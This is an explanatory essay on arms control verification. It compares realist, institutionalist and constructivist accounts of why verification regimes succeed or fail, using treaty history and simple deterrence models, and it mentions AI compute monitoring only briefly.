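# What Arms Control Verification Is For and Why Regimes Fail: Realist, Institutionalist and Constructivist Views, Applied to AI Compute Monitoring

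## What is verification, and how do the three schools differ?

Arms control is cooperation between rival states over the weapons they might use against each other. Most writers repeat the definition from a 1961 book by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. Their definition, quoted by Egel and Vaynman (2021) in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, includes "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that serve to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it.

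The parties to such an agreement need not like or trust each other, but they do need to believe that they gain from it. Signing is a risk, since one side may keep the limits while the other secretly ignores them. Donald Brennan, another strategist of the period, included risk in a rival definition, which says that arms control should reduce the hazards of armament by more than the controls themselves add. Michael Krepon revisited that definition in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Governments also differ over what the cooperation is for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) separates disarmament (dismantling weapons and the interests behind them) from stability (limiting weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and from advantage (holding a dangerous rival down while keeping one's own lead). According to Maurer, successful treaties have served several of these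 purposes at once.

Most practical experience with verification comes from nuclear weapons. Compute, meaning the hardware and operations used to train and run AI models, is now a candidate for verification too, because training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Few firms can make these chips, which are housed in large data centres that use a lot of power. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, which they cannot do with software or research ideas.

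### Monitoring and verification

A party complies with an agreement when its forces and activities stay within the limits the agreement sets. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing. Verification means judging, from that information and any other evidence, whether the party is complying. For example, monitoring might produce a satellite photograph of a new building, which analysts would then use in verification to judge whether the building hides forbidden missiles.

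A 1995 definition by a group of United Nations experts, reproduced in *The role of Verification in International Relations* (Kifleyesus-Matschie, 2006), treats verification as a single process of collecting data, analysing it and judging compliance. Distinguishing data collection from judging compliance is still useful, because the two can fail separately. A state may have excellent photographs but not know, or not want to say, whether they show a violation.

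The Congressional Research Service, in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), divides verification into five parts. Treaty language defines what counts as a violation. Monitoring systems gather data, and analysts sort it, compare sources and try to resolve ambiguities. Political leaders then evaluate the result, and if they conclude that the other side has broken the rules, they have to choose a response, from asking a private question to abandoning the treaty. The research service calls the evaluation step "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Some doubt always remains after the analysis, and someone has to decide how much the country can accept.

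On this account, a verification system aims to detect violations, deter them and build confidence between the parties. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists the same three aims and adds that detection is not enough unless the violator faces clear consequences.

No treaty is perfectly verifiable, so governments have to decide how much verification is enough. American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset it. This standard depends on breakout time, the time a party needs to go from compliance to a militarily significant violation. If breakout takes twelve months and the other side needs nine to prepare a response, monitoring has to detect the violation within three. The Reagan administration also wanted to detect militarily insignificant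 violations, because tolerating them would be politically damaging, but the research service finds that the two standards were similar in ratification hearings.

What counts as significant also depends on how low the limits are. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues point out that a hidden tenth of the arsenal matters far less when a state is allowed 4,000 warheads than when it is allowed 100.

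Verification is usually one part of a regime. The standard definition of a regime, from Krasner's *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982), is "principles, norms, rules, and decisionmaking procedures around which actor expectations converge" on a given issue. A regime is thus the rules, procedures and bodies through which states manage one issue, such as a class of weapons. It can be wider than any treaty. The nuclear non-proliferation regime includes a treaty, the inspection agreements states sign under it, the agency that carries out the inspections (the International Atomic Energy Agency), and a general expectation that most countries will not build a bomb. A regime can also run for a while without a treaty in force. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 agreement on strategic missiles and bombers, but each side agreed to observe its terms as long as the other did.

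### The tools

Checking starts from data declarations, in which each party lists the numbers, types and locations of the items that the treaty limits, and reports later changes. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, the two countries exchanged over 1,700 notifications in the first eleven months. A declaration by itself proves nothing, but if the treaty confines missiles to listed places, finding one anywhere else establishes a violation without a count of all the others.

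National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which it uses without the other side's help. The United States and Russia would run these systems for ordinary intelligence even without treaties, but a treaty can make them work better. The US–Soviet agreements of 1972 barred each side from interfering with the other's systems or deliberately hiding forces from them. SALT II also required visible differences between similar weapons that fell under different limits, such as bombers with and without nuclear cruise missiles.

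On-site inspection sends inspectors into the other side's territory, and happens only where an agreement allows it. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, was the first to use it extensively on the two countries' soil. Inspectors may arrive at short notice to check a base against its declaration, watch the destruction of a missile, or keep a permanent post outside a factory. START, signed in 1991, also allowed visits to "suspect sites" where forbidden activity might be going on.

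Consultative commissions are standing bodies where treaty parties discuss what the other verification tools find. A party can raise a puzzling observation and hear an explanation before making a public accusation. US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties have included such commissions since 1972. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the collapse of the INF Treaty in 2019 in significant part to the parties' failure to make full use of theirs.

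However, inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles will also see other things there, and may learn how to attack it. For Egel and Vaynman, this transparency–security trade-off is one reason two states often cannot reach an agreement they both want.

### One missile site, three readings

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have agreed to keep their long-range missiles at declared bases. A's satellites photograph a fenced compound in B's territory that B never declared. It has a hall long enough for a missile launcher and a road that can carry very heavy vehicles. The treaty lets A demand an inspection. What should the inspection achieve?

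Realism is the view that states without a common government above them seek security mainly through power, so their agreements reflect the balance of power. A realist advising A would want the inspectors to measure capability: how many missiles the hall could hold, how soon B could fire them, and whether they would change the outcome of a war. A handful of missiles among hundreds might not be worth a quarrel. If there were enough to tip the balance, the visit would be valuable because it would warn A to rearm. The realist would also ask what B's inspectors will learn on their own visits, because realists care about relative gains, the difference between what A gets and what B gets. If the treaty later breaks down, a realist looks first for a power shift, a change in capabilities large enough to alter what one party could gain outside the treaty.

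Institutionalism holds that self-interested states can sustain cooperation when institutions supply information and make cheating less worthwhile. Institutionalists worry less about the missiles themselves than about each state's doubt that the other is complying. A and B may both prefer a treaty that both keep, but each will leave if it suspects the other is cheating. The inspection should therefore establish, in a form both governments accept, whether the hall holds launchers or tractors, and showing that B is complying would be as valuable as catching it cheating. The possibility of an inspection can also discourage cheating before any inspection takes place. As the Congressional Research Service notes, a cheater who fears discovery has to build or alter facilities to hide its weapons, which adds expense and may leave it less sure that those weapons are militarily useful. Institutionalists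 tend to attribute breakdown to weak monitoring.

Constructivism is the view that shared ideas, identities and norms shape what states want and what they see as a threat. A constructivist would therefore first ask why the hall alarms A, when the same building in an ally's territory would not worry it. They would also watch how B responds to A's request. B might treat it as routine, defend the site by arguing from the treaty's terms, or deny that A has any right to ask, and each response would indicate a different attitude to the rule. Repeated visits may also change the officials who take part, until they follow the rule because they think it right or take it for granted, even when they would gain by breaking it. Constructivists call a rule followed in this way an internalised norm, and when a regime decays, they suspect that its norm was never internalised.

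Now suppose the inspectors find the hall empty, after B has delayed them for a month. The three schools could all describe this visit accurately while emphasizing different facts. The institutionalist is fairly content, though unhappy about the delay. The realist notes that B can still fill the hall next year. The constructivist focuses mostly on the month of obstruction.

These are ideal types, simplified on purpose to make the implications of each view easier to see. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, sort theories of regimes in much the same way, by whether they put power, interests or knowledge first. They complain that each camp spends more effort on proving itself superior than on asking how the theories might complement one another. Actual scholars often fit these types less neatly. Milner, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *Future of the International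 Order Survey (FIOS)*, asked 1,863 specialists in international relations which approach they follow. About 19 percent chose constructivism, 14 percent realism and 12 percent liberalism, which includes institutionalism, while 33 percent said they do not use such labels in their analysis. About 85 percent agreed that international institutions modify anarchy in important ways, which a strict realist would hesitate to say. Thirty-four percent agreed that norms and identities matter more than economic and military power in explaining change, and 35 percent disagreed.

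However, *The Myth of the Eclectic IR Scholar?* (2023) analysed the same survey and found that respondents who refused a label had beliefs structured similarly to everyone else's, and that those beliefs tracked their predictions about the world just as closely. Kifleyesus-Matschie applied all three kinds of theory to verification from 1945 to 1993 and judged that each had something to contribute. The theories helped explain how states behaved in negotiations, but were much less useful for explaining how well the resulting systems worked.

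### Four outcomes that people call failure

The schools often talk past each other because "failure" covers at least four different events.

- The parties never reach an agreement. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests and could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled in 1963 for a treaty that left underground testing legal.
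- A party cheats in secret. Iraq belonged to the non-proliferation treaty and accepted inspections, but in practice the inspectors concentrated on material and facilities that states had declared. Iraq's clandestine weapons programme came to light only in 1991.
- A party leaves openly. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited missile defences for thirty years.
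- The rules remain but no longer limit what matters, because technology or military plans have moved past them, or because they limited little to begin with. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 2,200, but only as of a single day, 31 December 2012, and with no agreed definition of what to count. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, told the Senate that it simply codified reductions the two sides had already announced.

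A real case can fit more than one item on this list. The INF Treaty ended in a withdrawal after each side accused the other of cheating and a commission could not resolve the accusations. New START had expired by April 2026 without anyone having to withdraw, and the failure lies in the lack of a successor treaty.

The usual cause of failure appears to differ depending on which cases a study counts. Failed negotiations are full of quarrels over inspection, so a study of them will make verification look decisive, even though some of those quarrels were cover for something else. Kifleyesus-Matschie describes the talks on conventional forces in central Europe, where the Soviet Union insisted on monitoring by national technical means alone, a demand that kept the talks fruitless for thirteen years and spared Moscow from saying that it did not want to give up its superiority. Secret violations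 also make monitoring look like the problem, almost by construction, since a violation stays secret only where monitoring is weak (and those that nobody has discovered appear in no count at all). A state that openly withdraws has nothing left to hide, so researchers look for causes in power, threat perceptions and domestic politics. When the rules are empty, they look to drafting, new technology, or parties that never cared much about the purpose. A study that starts from a list of signed treaties leaves out every agreement that states failed to make, and with them much of the evidence that verification is an obstacle.

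Judgments of failure also depend on whether one counts violations or endings. Hasenclever and colleagues distinguish a regime's effectiveness, which covers both whether members keep the rules and whether the regime achieves its purpose, from its resilience, which is its ability to last under outside pressure. The two can differ widely. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but Egel and Vaynman observe that the treaty survived and that the two governments went on to negotiate the INF Treaty and START while the violation was still outstanding. If failure means violation, the ABM Treaty failed in those years and Moscow was to blame, but if it means ending, the treaty failed in 2002, when the United States withdrew.

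## What is verification for in the realist view, and why do power shifts end regimes?

Realists think that a state signs a treaty because the terms suit it at the time and stays for as long as they still do, and that verification does not give it a reason to stay. The ABM Treaty is consistent with this view, since it survived a Soviet violation and ended only when the United States no longer wanted it.

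In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) derives this view from five assumptions. No authority stands above states, every state has some ability to attack others, and no state can be sure what another intends. States want to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. None of these assumptions alone makes states compete, but together they lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek more power than their rivals have. Rivals can still cooperate, but cooperation is harder because one side may cheat, or may gain more than the other even if both comply. Cheating on arms agreements is especially dangerous because a cheater can sometimes change the military balance fast enough to defeat its victim.

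### What a realist wants from verification

Under these assumptions, verification is most urgently needed for warning. Mearsheimer, setting out the institutionalists' case, says that better information makes cheats more likely to be caught and, more importantly, gives victims time to protect themselves.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) shows why time matters. Two states can each cooperate or defect, and the main reason they arm against each other is fear of cooperating while the other defects. A state that could not survive being exploited in this way has to defect first, even when it would prefer mutual cooperation. A state that could survive can wait to see what its rival does and then respond, so the two no longer have to choose at the same moment without knowing what the other will do. Early warning has the same effect because it reduces what the victim loses before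 it reacts.

The amount of warning a government needs depends on how vulnerable it feels. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Such groups would also disagree about whether a given inspection system was adequate, however well they understood it.

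Verification also helps a state protect its relative position. Mearsheimer holds that relative gains matter even when nobody can cheat, because a state that gains more from an honest bargain can turn the difference into military strength and use it later. He draws on Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), which argues that institutionalists misread what realists say about anarchy. He also cites Stephen Krasner's study of international communications, where governments worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. This is why the realist in the missile-site example cared about what B's inspectors would learn, even if both sides complied.

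The remaining purpose is intelligence, which a realist would value even if the treaty were worthless. Monitoring overlaps so heavily with spying that governments have often quarrelled over which methods are legitimate. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes these disputes to surveillance technology advancing faster than the law. American and Soviet negotiators first relied on national technical means, such as satellites, and only later added data exchanges and on-site inspections, according to UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019). A realist would expect that order, because a state can keep using its satellites after a treaty ends.

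### After detection, what?

Warning is useful only to a state that can act on it. The American strategist Fred Iklé examined this problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (RAND Corporation, 1960) and again in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). Most of the debate at the time was about how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Iklé argued that even a high risk of detection will not deter a government that expects to escape the penalty.

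The argument depends on several steps in sequence. Inspectors have to find the violation, and the victim has to believe the evidence and persuade others of it. The victim then has to respond, and the response has to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Better sensors help only with the early steps.

Deterrence also depends on the kind of response. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains Iklé's distinction between restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it was before the agreement, and punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. If the victim will only restore the balance, the cheat reasons "heads you lose, tails we're even", because getting caught would leave it no worse off than before the agreement.

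Some simple arithmetic, which is not Iklé's own, shows how strong the point is. Let G be what a state gains from successful cheating, p the chance that the other side detects it, and q the chance that the other side then responds. If the response merely restores the balance, the cheat can expect to gain (1 − pq) × G. This is above zero unless detection and response are both certain, so cheating always pays. Now suppose that the response also imposes a cost, C. Deterrence then requires

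C > G × (1 − pq) / pq.

If the chance of detection is 90 percent and a response is certain, a penalty of about a ninth of the gain from cheating is enough to deter it. If the victim responds only 30 percent of the time, the penalty has to be 2.7 times the gain. Perfect detection would lower that only to 2.3 times, whereas doubling the chance of a response to 60 percent, with detection still at 90 percent, would lower it to 0.85 times. Once detection is fairly good, a government that wants to deter cheating should focus more on its willingness to respond than on improving detection.

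Iklé doubted that victims of a violation would have the resolve to punish it. Punishment takes what the 1961 article called a double sacrifice, because the victim must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. The victim may also not want to endanger other policies over a violation that has already happened. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and expected little from world opinion because people forget violations quickly.

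Roberts adds that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the non-proliferation treaty, and East Asian states took little interest in doing the same with Iraq. Governments that do not want to act can also dispute the evidence. The Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its clients were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, and American accusations carried less weight afterwards.

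Some of what Roberts reports is awkward for realists, though. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions were instrumental in changing its decisions. Roberts also thinks that without a global arms control regime, governments would not have had the will to impose such harsh disarmament terms on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. If so, the chance of a response depends partly on institutions, and institutions do more than reflect power. A realist would answer that governments could impose those terms because a coalition had just defeated Iraq's army.

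### Can rivals cooperate at all?

Realists agree that power matters and disagree about how much room it leaves for arms control. Mearsheimer leaves some. Rivals can strike deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and that satisfy their worries about cheating, and the Cold War treaties are Mearsheimer's example. (The institutionalists Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin wrote a reply.)

The British-American strategist Colin Gray sets out an "arms control paradox" in *House of Cards* (1992): the more strongly states are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Bauer, who thinks arms control is still useful, summarizes the paradox as the claim that arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". On this view, Britain and France need no treaty to keep them from attacking each other, while states that do need one will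 not sign a treaty that meaningfully limits their weapons.

The paradox is hard to test because it depends on what counts as "needed" and what "matters". Bitter rivals signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, but Gray can reply that the treaty was unimportant or that relations had already begun to improve, and a similar reply is available for any treaty. The paradox also assumes that states arm mainly because they want to fight. If they arm partly out of fear, limits may be most useful when relations are bad. Michael Krepon took that view. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of his history of arms control, quotes the warning that deterrence "without some form of reassurance is unsafe".

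Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser reach a similar conclusion from realist premises. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), Jervis wrote that the fundamental postulate of arms control is that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common. Neither superpower gained from having to strike first for fear that the other would. An agreement that removes this pressure makes a state safer, as a new submarine does, and the state can want it for equally selfish reasons. Glaser called this "cooperation as self-help". In GW Research (2012), he called it "a grave mistake" to look at power alone, since distance, water and nuclear weapons can protect a state from a much richer rival. He counts this work as defensive realism, in contrast with Mearsheimer's offensive realism, which holds that states try to gain as much relative power as they can.

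Glaser also thinks that institutions can supply useful information about a rival's motives, which would make verification more valuable than Mearsheimer allows. Mearsheimer later objected that Glaser's theory is normative, in that it describes what sensible states ought to do, and so cannot explain what they actually do. This objection is fair if the question is why regimes collapse, but it has less force for a government deciding whether to sign a treaty, because that government wants to know what it ought to do.

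Jervis concedes a good deal to Gray, agreeing that conflicts of political interest cause most wars and that technical agreements do not remove those conflicts. He credits the great progress of the late 1980s more to Soviet liberalisation than to new technology, clever diplomacy or shifts in the balance of power. This also counts against hard realism, because the decisive change took place inside one of the two states.

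A state can also use an agreement to gain an advantage, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* gives several reasons why the other side might still sign. The other side's leaders may misjudge the terms, or need a diplomatic success at home. Each side may gain a different advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited Japan to six tons of battleships for every ten tons allowed to the United States, but it also stopped the United States from fortifying its bases in the western Pacific. Each side may also expect time to work in its favour.

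Something like this happened inside the American government over the ABM Treaty. Defence secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted missile defences at twelve sites because they believed American electronics would produce a far better system than the Soviets could build. By late 1969 they could see that Congress would pay for only two, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviets to whatever Congress allowed the United States. When Congress seemed more willing to fund sites the following year, they regretted the treaty offer, and in 1971 the Defense Department asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The treaty as signed allowed each side two.

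A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test of a component would have been a violation. But Laird and Packard preferred a treaty that allowed some deployment and testing, and accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that American engineers could keep working. Advocates of advantage also insisted on a withdrawal clause, over Soviet objections. Verifiability was one of several things they wanted from the treaty, and they gave some of it up to keep their options open.

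### The case against arms control today

Two recent publications from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, update Gray's argument. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Russia and China are building up their militaries to displace the United States as the leading power, so neither will accept limits that matter. Trachtenberg would keep talking to both but would not negotiate. The paper mainly criticises Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States and has proposed parallel talks with Moscow and Beijing. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, lists five "fallacies" behind a century of American policy, including the beliefs that negotiating improves political relations and that rivals will comply with what they sign. Dodge argues that rivals ignore treaties when it suits them and use them to hold back American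 programmes, and recommends that Washington appoint a "Red Team" to look for these errors before it negotiates again.

Both works are policy advocacy. Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official who wants the United States to modernise its nuclear forces without delay, and the Smith Richardson and Sarah Scaife foundations supported Dodge's study. The history is sometimes imprecise. Dodge writes that the ABM Treaty prohibited American research on missile defence, whereas Maurer shows that research short of testing stayed legal because officials like Laird wanted it to. Maurer's evidence also undermines the contrast between a trusting United States and calculating rivals, since American officials also sought an advantage and still reached an agreement.

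Trachtenberg's argument also depends on what governments want, not only on power. Mearsheimer expects states to compete even if they all want only to survive, while Trachtenberg expects Russia and China to compete because of their governments' aims. If those aims changed, Trachtenberg's reason for expecting failure would disappear, but Mearsheimer's would remain. Trachtenberg also provides, perhaps unintentionally, an argument for inspection. Without New START inspections, Trachtenberg writes, Russia "may have already uploaded" extra warheads onto its existing missiles, a claim that is uncertain because nobody has been allowed to check.

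### How a power shift ends a regime

In the realist explanation, a regime can collapse even if no one cheats. Choi's (2021) University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, sets out a version that goes back to the realist Robert Gilpin. States write rules that match the balance of power when they sign, but their economies then grow at different rates. The state that has gained power wants the rules rewritten to reflect its new strength, while the state that has lost ground defends the old ones. If the rising state does not get its way, it breaks the rules or leaves.

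Suppose A and B, the two rivals with the suspicious missile site, agree to a limit of 100 missiles each. Both could have afforded 200, so a race would have ended in a tie, and the treaty simply saves them money. Fifteen years later, A can afford 400 missiles and B still only 200, so the same limit now denies A a two-to-one lead. A asks for new limits of 200 missiles for itself and 100 for B, B refuses, and A gives notice that it is withdrawing from the treaty.

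If A would win a race by two to one anyway, B could concede the ratio and save the cost of racing, so its refusal needs explaining. Choi's explanation, borrowed from the political scientist James Fearon, is that states have an incentive to misrepresent their capabilities to get a better deal. B cannot tell how much of A's claim is bluff, and it may also suspect that A will demand more later. The underlying difficulty, as Jervis argued in 1978, is that a government that is content today cannot bind itself or its successors to stay content.

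Inspectors can do little about any of this. They can confirm that each side has exactly 100 missiles, but the change is in what A could build, which depends on factories and budgets that the treaty does not cover. Choi considers whether institutions could help both sides renegotiate by giving them accurate information about these too, but finds no sign in the case studies that the information was ever good enough for great powers to get through a power shift peacefully.

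The declining state may also be the one that leaves the treaty. Jervis points out in a 1991 essay that a government which expects its position to get much worse can rationally go to war even when striking first brings only a slight advantage. By the same logic, it might leave a treaty early, while it can still compete. The shift in power can also come from a state outside the treaty. Trachtenberg stresses that the United States now faces two major nuclear powers, and a treaty that fixes parity between Washington and Moscow does not limit the Chinese forces that Washington also has to deter.

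### Which regimes survive a shift?

Some security institutions have survived large shifts in power, which a simple version of the theory cannot explain. Choi proposes that survival depends on two features. The first is the number of great powers in the institution, because each one can challenge the rules and makes bargaining harder. A great power here means a state that could put up a serious fight against the strongest state in the world. The second is whom the rules bind. Great powers will not obey rules that obstruct their strategic interests, but minor powers usually have to obey rules that great powers enforce. The most durable institution would therefore have one great power and rules that mainly restrain minor powers.

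| Institution | Great powers inside | Whom the rules mainly bind | Power shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe, from 1815 | All of them | Great and minor powers alike | Rise of industrial Britain | Worked for over three decades, then collapsed in the Crimean War |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), from 1968 | Several | Minor powers | End of the Cold War | Remained effective, with some coordination problems |
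| NATO | One, the United States | Minor powers | End of the Cold War | Remained effective |

The comparison provides some evidence, but it is weak because there are only three cases. The Concert and NATO differ both in how many great powers belong and in whom the rules bind, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters. Only the NPT helps to separate the two, because it has several great powers and has lasted anyway, which suggests that whom the rules bind may matter more. NATO is also a poor guide to treaties between rivals because it is an alliance, whose members want one another to be strong.

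Choi's definition of success is generous too. An institution counts as effective if its members cooperate in good faith on a security problem and do not fight each other, whether or not they solve it. The dissertation's case study of the NPT is North Korea, which left the treaty and built nuclear weapons. A stricter definition would count this case as a failure, because a minor power defied the rules and several great powers failed to stop it.

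If Choi is right, the prospects for classic arms control are poor. A treaty in which two great powers limit their own forces binds the states that are able to refuse. An agreement between the United States and China on AI compute would do the same. Choi does allow that regimes can withstand small shifts in power. Great powers can appeal to their common interest in survival, and a strong group of them may be able to isolate a defiant member or link the dispute to other things that member wants.

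### Does the theory predict anything?

The explanation then depends on the difference between a small shift and a significant one. Choi describes military potential in terms of industrialisation, total wealth and population, which researchers can measure. But a prediction also requires a threshold, set in advance, for how far these must move before a regime is in danger. Without one, the reasoning easily becomes circular, because researchers can call a shift significant whenever a regime collapses and explain any survival by saying that the shift was small or that the members adjusted. Some state is always growing faster than another, so a historian can find a power shift before any collapse.

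NATO shows the difficulty. Mearsheimer wrote in 1994 that, with the Soviet Union gone, the alliance "must either disappear or reconstitute itself" to fit the new distribution of power. It survived and took in new members and new tasks. That could count as reconstitution, but a forecast that allows for both disappearance and survival is hard to prove wrong. Choi considers Mearsheimer "essentially correct" about reconstitution and asks how it was supposed to happen. In Choi's reading, the realist Stephen Walt's theory of alliances made the bolder prediction that an anti-Soviet alliance would break up once the threat had gone, which proved wrong.

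Timing is also a problem. Choi calls the end of the Cold War arguably the most significant power shift of the last century, but the ABM Treaty lasted another decade after the Soviet Union dissolved. A realist can say that the United States waited until missile defence seemed worth having. That is plausible and fits what Laird and Packard intended, but it makes technology and American politics part of the explanation.

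Realists can reasonably reply that their theory identifies a source of pressure and need not predict the year in which a regime gives way. Smoking causes cancer, even though some smokers live to ninety. The theory does imply that regimes should end more often after large shifts in power than after small ones, and researchers can check that with enough cases. Choi cites statistical work by Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues which finds that alliances are more likely to end, and states more likely to break alliance treaties, after structural changes of this kind. The same work finds that democracies break these treaties less often, which power alone does not explain (Choi suspects that the type of government signals how threatening a state is). This evidence concerns alliances rather than arms control treaties, but it is at least a test of the theory, since the results could have contradicted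 it.

Realists can also say that they are entitled to improve their theory. Even Legro and Moravcsik (1999), critics of contemporary realism, accept that research programmes advance by refining old theories to deal with anomalies. Choi's two conditions are such a refinement, and they exclude some outcomes. It would count against them if treaties that bind several great powers regularly outlasted large power shifts, or if institutions with one great power and rules for the weak regularly collapsed. Glaser's additions are harder to judge, because once a realist may appeal to geography, the ease of defence and the rival's motives as well as to power, one of them can explain almost any outcome, and a power shift is no longer the obvious explanation when a regime ends.

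## What is verification for in the institutionalist view, and how does weak monitoring end regimes?

Institutionalists see the world much as realists do. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, their reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) disagree with him about what can be done about uncertainty. A state that cannot tell what its rival is doing has to plan for the worst and pay for defences against threats that may not exist. With better information, it could plan for what is likely. Keohane and Martin point out that realists have always valued intelligence, so they should also value an institution that supplies it.

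Information might also ease worries about relative gains. An institution that discloses its members' military spending and capacities can show a worried state whether its partner is gaining more. Keohane and Martin have an alliance in mind, though, and between rivals the same disclosure could just as well confirm the fear. They also cite Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains matter little when the absolute gains from cooperation are large, or when more than two states take part. The main treaties on American and Soviet missiles had only two parties, so the finding applies to them only if the absolute gains were large.

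### What the information is for

Like realists, institutionalists want early warning of violations, but they mainly hope that governments will not cheat if they expect to be caught.

Monitoring also lets a state that keeps the rules prove it. In *Trust but Verify*, Abbott (1993) examined the major arms control treaties of the previous thirty years and distinguished two ways they produce information. In what Abbott calls verification, each party uses its own resources to gather information about the others. Most of this is monitoring, since the judgment about compliance comes later. In assurance, each party collects information about itself and gives it to the others. States use satellites to gather information about others, data declarations are a form of assurance, and on-site inspection involves some of both because the host has to let the inspectors in.

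Assurance is convincing only if a cheat would find it hard to imitate. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety* (2006), Antonia Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, describes how the superpowers opened the roofs of missile silos when the other side's satellite was passing over, so that the other side could see the declared missiles were still inside. This is harder to fake than a written declaration.

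A state can also comply and be unable to show it. In the 1980s Congress insisted that the Reagan administration's tests of space-based missile defences stay within the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which banned the testing of "components". The Defense Department set up a legal unit to review each test against intricate internal rules. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that the unit applied these rules conscientiously, and that it usually approved a test because low power or some other design limit kept the device from working as a component. But the rules were secret, and an outsider could not necessarily observe the limits. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

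The remaining purpose of verification is to settle ambiguous cases before anyone retaliates. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over its missile silos while crews worked on them, although it had promised not to conceal its forces from Soviet satellites. The two sides resolved the problem in SALT II, which banned such shelters. They handled Soviet radars less well. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where it was debatable whether they were still on the edge. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to put the Krasnoyarsk radar 700 kilometres inside the border.

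These purposes can conflict. Antonia Chayes, who has read the classified minutes of the US–Soviet consultative commission, found little cooperation and a lot of finger-pointing during the Reagan years. The participants used the meetings to announce what they had caught the other side doing, hoping to deter more of it. Such accusations make it harder for either side to admit that something it has built, such as a radar, needs explaining.

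### When does compliance pay?

Game theorists express the deterrent argument as a repeated game. Suppose A and B each choose every year whether to comply or cheat. As long as both comply, each receives a payoff of c a year. A state that cheats receives an extra g that year. The other state detects the cheating with probability p and, if it does, stops cooperating permanently from the following year. The cheating state then receives d a year, which is less than c. A payoff next year is worth δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

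A state that cheats once gains g immediately. In every later year it can expect to lose p(c − d), because with probability p it receives d where it would have received c. All those later years together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times one year's loss. So compliance pays when

g ≤ δp(c − d)/(1 − δ).

The same condition covers a state that plans to cheat every year until someone catches it, because it faces the same odds each time.

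If c = 3, d = 1, g = 4 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 18p, and compliance is rational when p is at least 4/18, or about 0.22. With these illustrative numbers, monitoring that misses three violations in four would still deter cheating, because a cheat risks losing all the treaty's future benefits for one year's gain. This explains why institutionalists do not ask for perfect verification.

The result depends heavily on how much the government cares about the future. If δ falls to 0.8, the required detection rate rises to 50 percent. If δ falls to 0.5, as it might for leaders who expect a war or a coup soon, even certain detection is not enough.

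If δ is again 0.9 but cheating brings a gain of 20, the state cheats even if it is sure of being found out, because the right-hand side can never exceed 18. Better inspectors cannot change this, so the realist diagnosis applies. A power shift can also change d, the state's payoff once cooperation has ended. A state that has grown strong enough to win an arms race has less to fear from one, so its d is higher. If d rises above c, the state has no reason to cheat in secret, because it does better by leaving. Institutionalists and realists are therefore often arguing about different terms of the same inequality.

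The model also assumes that discovery always leads to punishment. If victims sometimes fail to respond, as Iklé expected, p has to be the chance that a violation is both discovered and punished, which is lower than the chance of discovery alone.

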